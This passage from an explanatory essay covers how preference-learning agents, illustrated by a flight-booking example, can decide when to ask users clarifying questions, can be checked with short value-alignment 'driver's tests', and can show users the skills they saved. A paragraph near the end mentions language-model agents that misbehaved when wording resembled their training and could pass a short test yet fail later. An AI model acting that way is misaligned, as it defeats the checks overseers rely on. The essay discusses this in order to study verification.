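An agent can also ask the user questions. The useful ones are about cases where the explanations that still fit the recording predict different choices, as with SMARTedit's version spaces. For example, the agent could ask the traveller to choose between flight C, which is direct but lands at 15:00, and flight D, which stops once but lands at 11:30.

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the traveller cares about avoiding stops rather than punctuality. More bookings like flight B can't change those odds, but the traveller's answer to a question about flights C and D can. If the traveller values whichever they care about at £120, and answers as inconsistently as they book, an answer in favour of flight D makes the odds 11 to 4 in favour of punctuality, a probability of 73%. An answer in favour of flight C raises the probability that they are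 avoiding stops from 80% to 98%.

Questions take up the user's time, so the agent also has to decide whether one is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called REVOIR. A language model lists possible intentions and weighs how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much each answer would improve on acting immediately, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is positive.

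If the agent books flight C without asking, the traveller has a 20% chance of losing £120 in value, an expected loss of £24. Asking about flights C and D, with answers as unreliable as before, reduces the expected loss to about £10. The question is therefore worth asking if answering it would bother the traveller less than losing £14. Asking whether they dislike flight A's airline might remove more uncertainty about their preferences, but it would be worth nothing here because neither C nor D is on that airline. For this reason, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer to judge questions by the value of the information they provide rather than the amount.

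Whether the agent should ask also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. If the traveller could correct the booking free of charge, with £2 worth of effort, acting immediately would have an expected cost of only 40p, and the agent might reasonably not ask. In a question-answering test, REVOIR accounted for users' ability to correct it afterwards.

In a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it used about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, so thinking more about a vague request evidently doesn't make an agent more inclined to check its interpretation. Language models simulated all the users, so the study can't show how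 many questions real people would tolerate.

An agent can only ask about explanations it has considered. In *Interpretable Human-in-the-Loop In-Context Preference Learning Via Preference Boundaries*, Chen, Shah and Bobu had a model propose five preferences that might explain a user's correction, and a person picked the closest. One user wanted books arranged by colour. The model ranked that explanation fourth on average, often behind versions of alphabetical order, but the person could still choose it. Accuracy on the task was 75%, compared with 20% when the model worked alone from the same correction. Working alone, the model tended to fall back on alphabetical order even when the correction contradicted it. The test was preliminary, with five trials per task, but a short list seems a good way to help people whose reasons are uncommon.

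Even a well-chosen question may only replace one inferred preference with another, without revealing the reason for it. If the traveller chooses flight D, the agent can infer that they want to land before noon, but not whether this is because they dislike afternoons or because they want to be on time for the meeting. To find out, the agent has to ask another question, such as which flight they would take if the meeting were in the evening, and it can only ask that if it has already considered the meeting as a possible reason.

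### A driver's test for values

Questions can also check an agent that has finished learning. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driver's test, a short set of questions that someone could give to any agent. They call a policy π aligned to within ε if, from every situation *s*,

*V**(*s*) − *V*π(*s*) ≤ ε,

where *V** is the most value the person could get from that situation and *V*π is how much they would get from the agent. Perfect alignment means that ε is zero.

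Each answer the agent gives limits what its values could be. Suppose the traveller would pay £120 to land before noon and £20 to avoid a stop. An agent that picks flight D over flight C must value the early arrival more than the direct flight. If it would pay £100 more to land before noon but not £150 more, it must value the early arrival at between £100 and £150. It could still wrongly pay £145 or refuse to pay £105, but if the flights differ only in price and arrival time, its choice can't leave the traveller more than £30 worse off. Further questions would narrow the range.

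Brown and colleagues construct such tests by comparing the best action in each situation with the alternatives, then removing redundant comparisons. In one simulated world, a robot has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. The test needs only two questions: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and whether it would rather walk on land than through water.

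The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must consistently pursue some reward function, and its reward must be a weighted sum of features that it shares with the person. If the agent's features don't include whether anyone is waiting, no set of weights will represent the traveller's value. The tester also needs access to the agent's rewards or its preferences between whole courses of action. Observing single actions can't prove perfect alignment, because the agent might act differently the next time.

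A language-model agent may not satisfy the first of these assumptions. The models that answered ordinary questions well but misbehaved when the wording resembled their training did not apply the same values to every question. Such an agent could pass a short test and fail later, so the test would need to vary its wording and circumstances as well as the choices.

Another problem is that most people can't write down their own values as weights. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues generated tests from a person's choices between pairs of routes. With simulated people, the best tests were always right, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time. That accuracy would be useful for a warning, but it is a weak basis for letting an agent spend someone's money unsupervised.

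### Reading the skill before saving it

The products offer a simpler check, which is to let users read the skill. In Anthropic's version, users have to expand a card to see the instructions, and they can later highlight a passage and tell Claude how to change it. Anthropic also recommends trying several prompts to see whether Claude loads the skill when it should. This would reveal a badly written description, but Claude could load the skill every time and still follow the wrong rule inside it.

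Users who read the skill should be good at catching wrong steps. If it tells the agent to book a single ticket, a traveller who always books a return will remember doing something different. A wrong reason is harder to catch. "Choose a direct flight" matches what the traveller did, because flight B was direct, even if they chose it for another reason. A traveller skimming the skill could easily accept the rule, and no experiment seems to have tested how often users notice this kind of error. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite evidence that people can even explain choices they did not make, so some users might justify a reason the agent had made up.

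However, Morris and colleagues' participants described their own weights well when given a list of attributes. This suggests that the way a skill presents a rule could make a large difference. "Choose a direct flight, even if it lands after the meeting starts" has almost the same effect as the shorter rule in most searches, but the traveller would probably object to it immediately. Noticing that a rule needs to change is the hard part, and editing it afterwards is straightforward, as it was for Alloy's users.

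An agent could show the user both the instructions and what the skill would do in a few new cases. It could start with the recorded trip and change one detail at a time, such as the price, the arrival time, the day of the week or the time of the meeting, then display the flight it would book in each case. The traveller would see it choose flight C and could explain about the meeting. Someone who doesn't fly on Saturdays would see a Saturday departure and could reject it, even if they had not thought to mention the rule.
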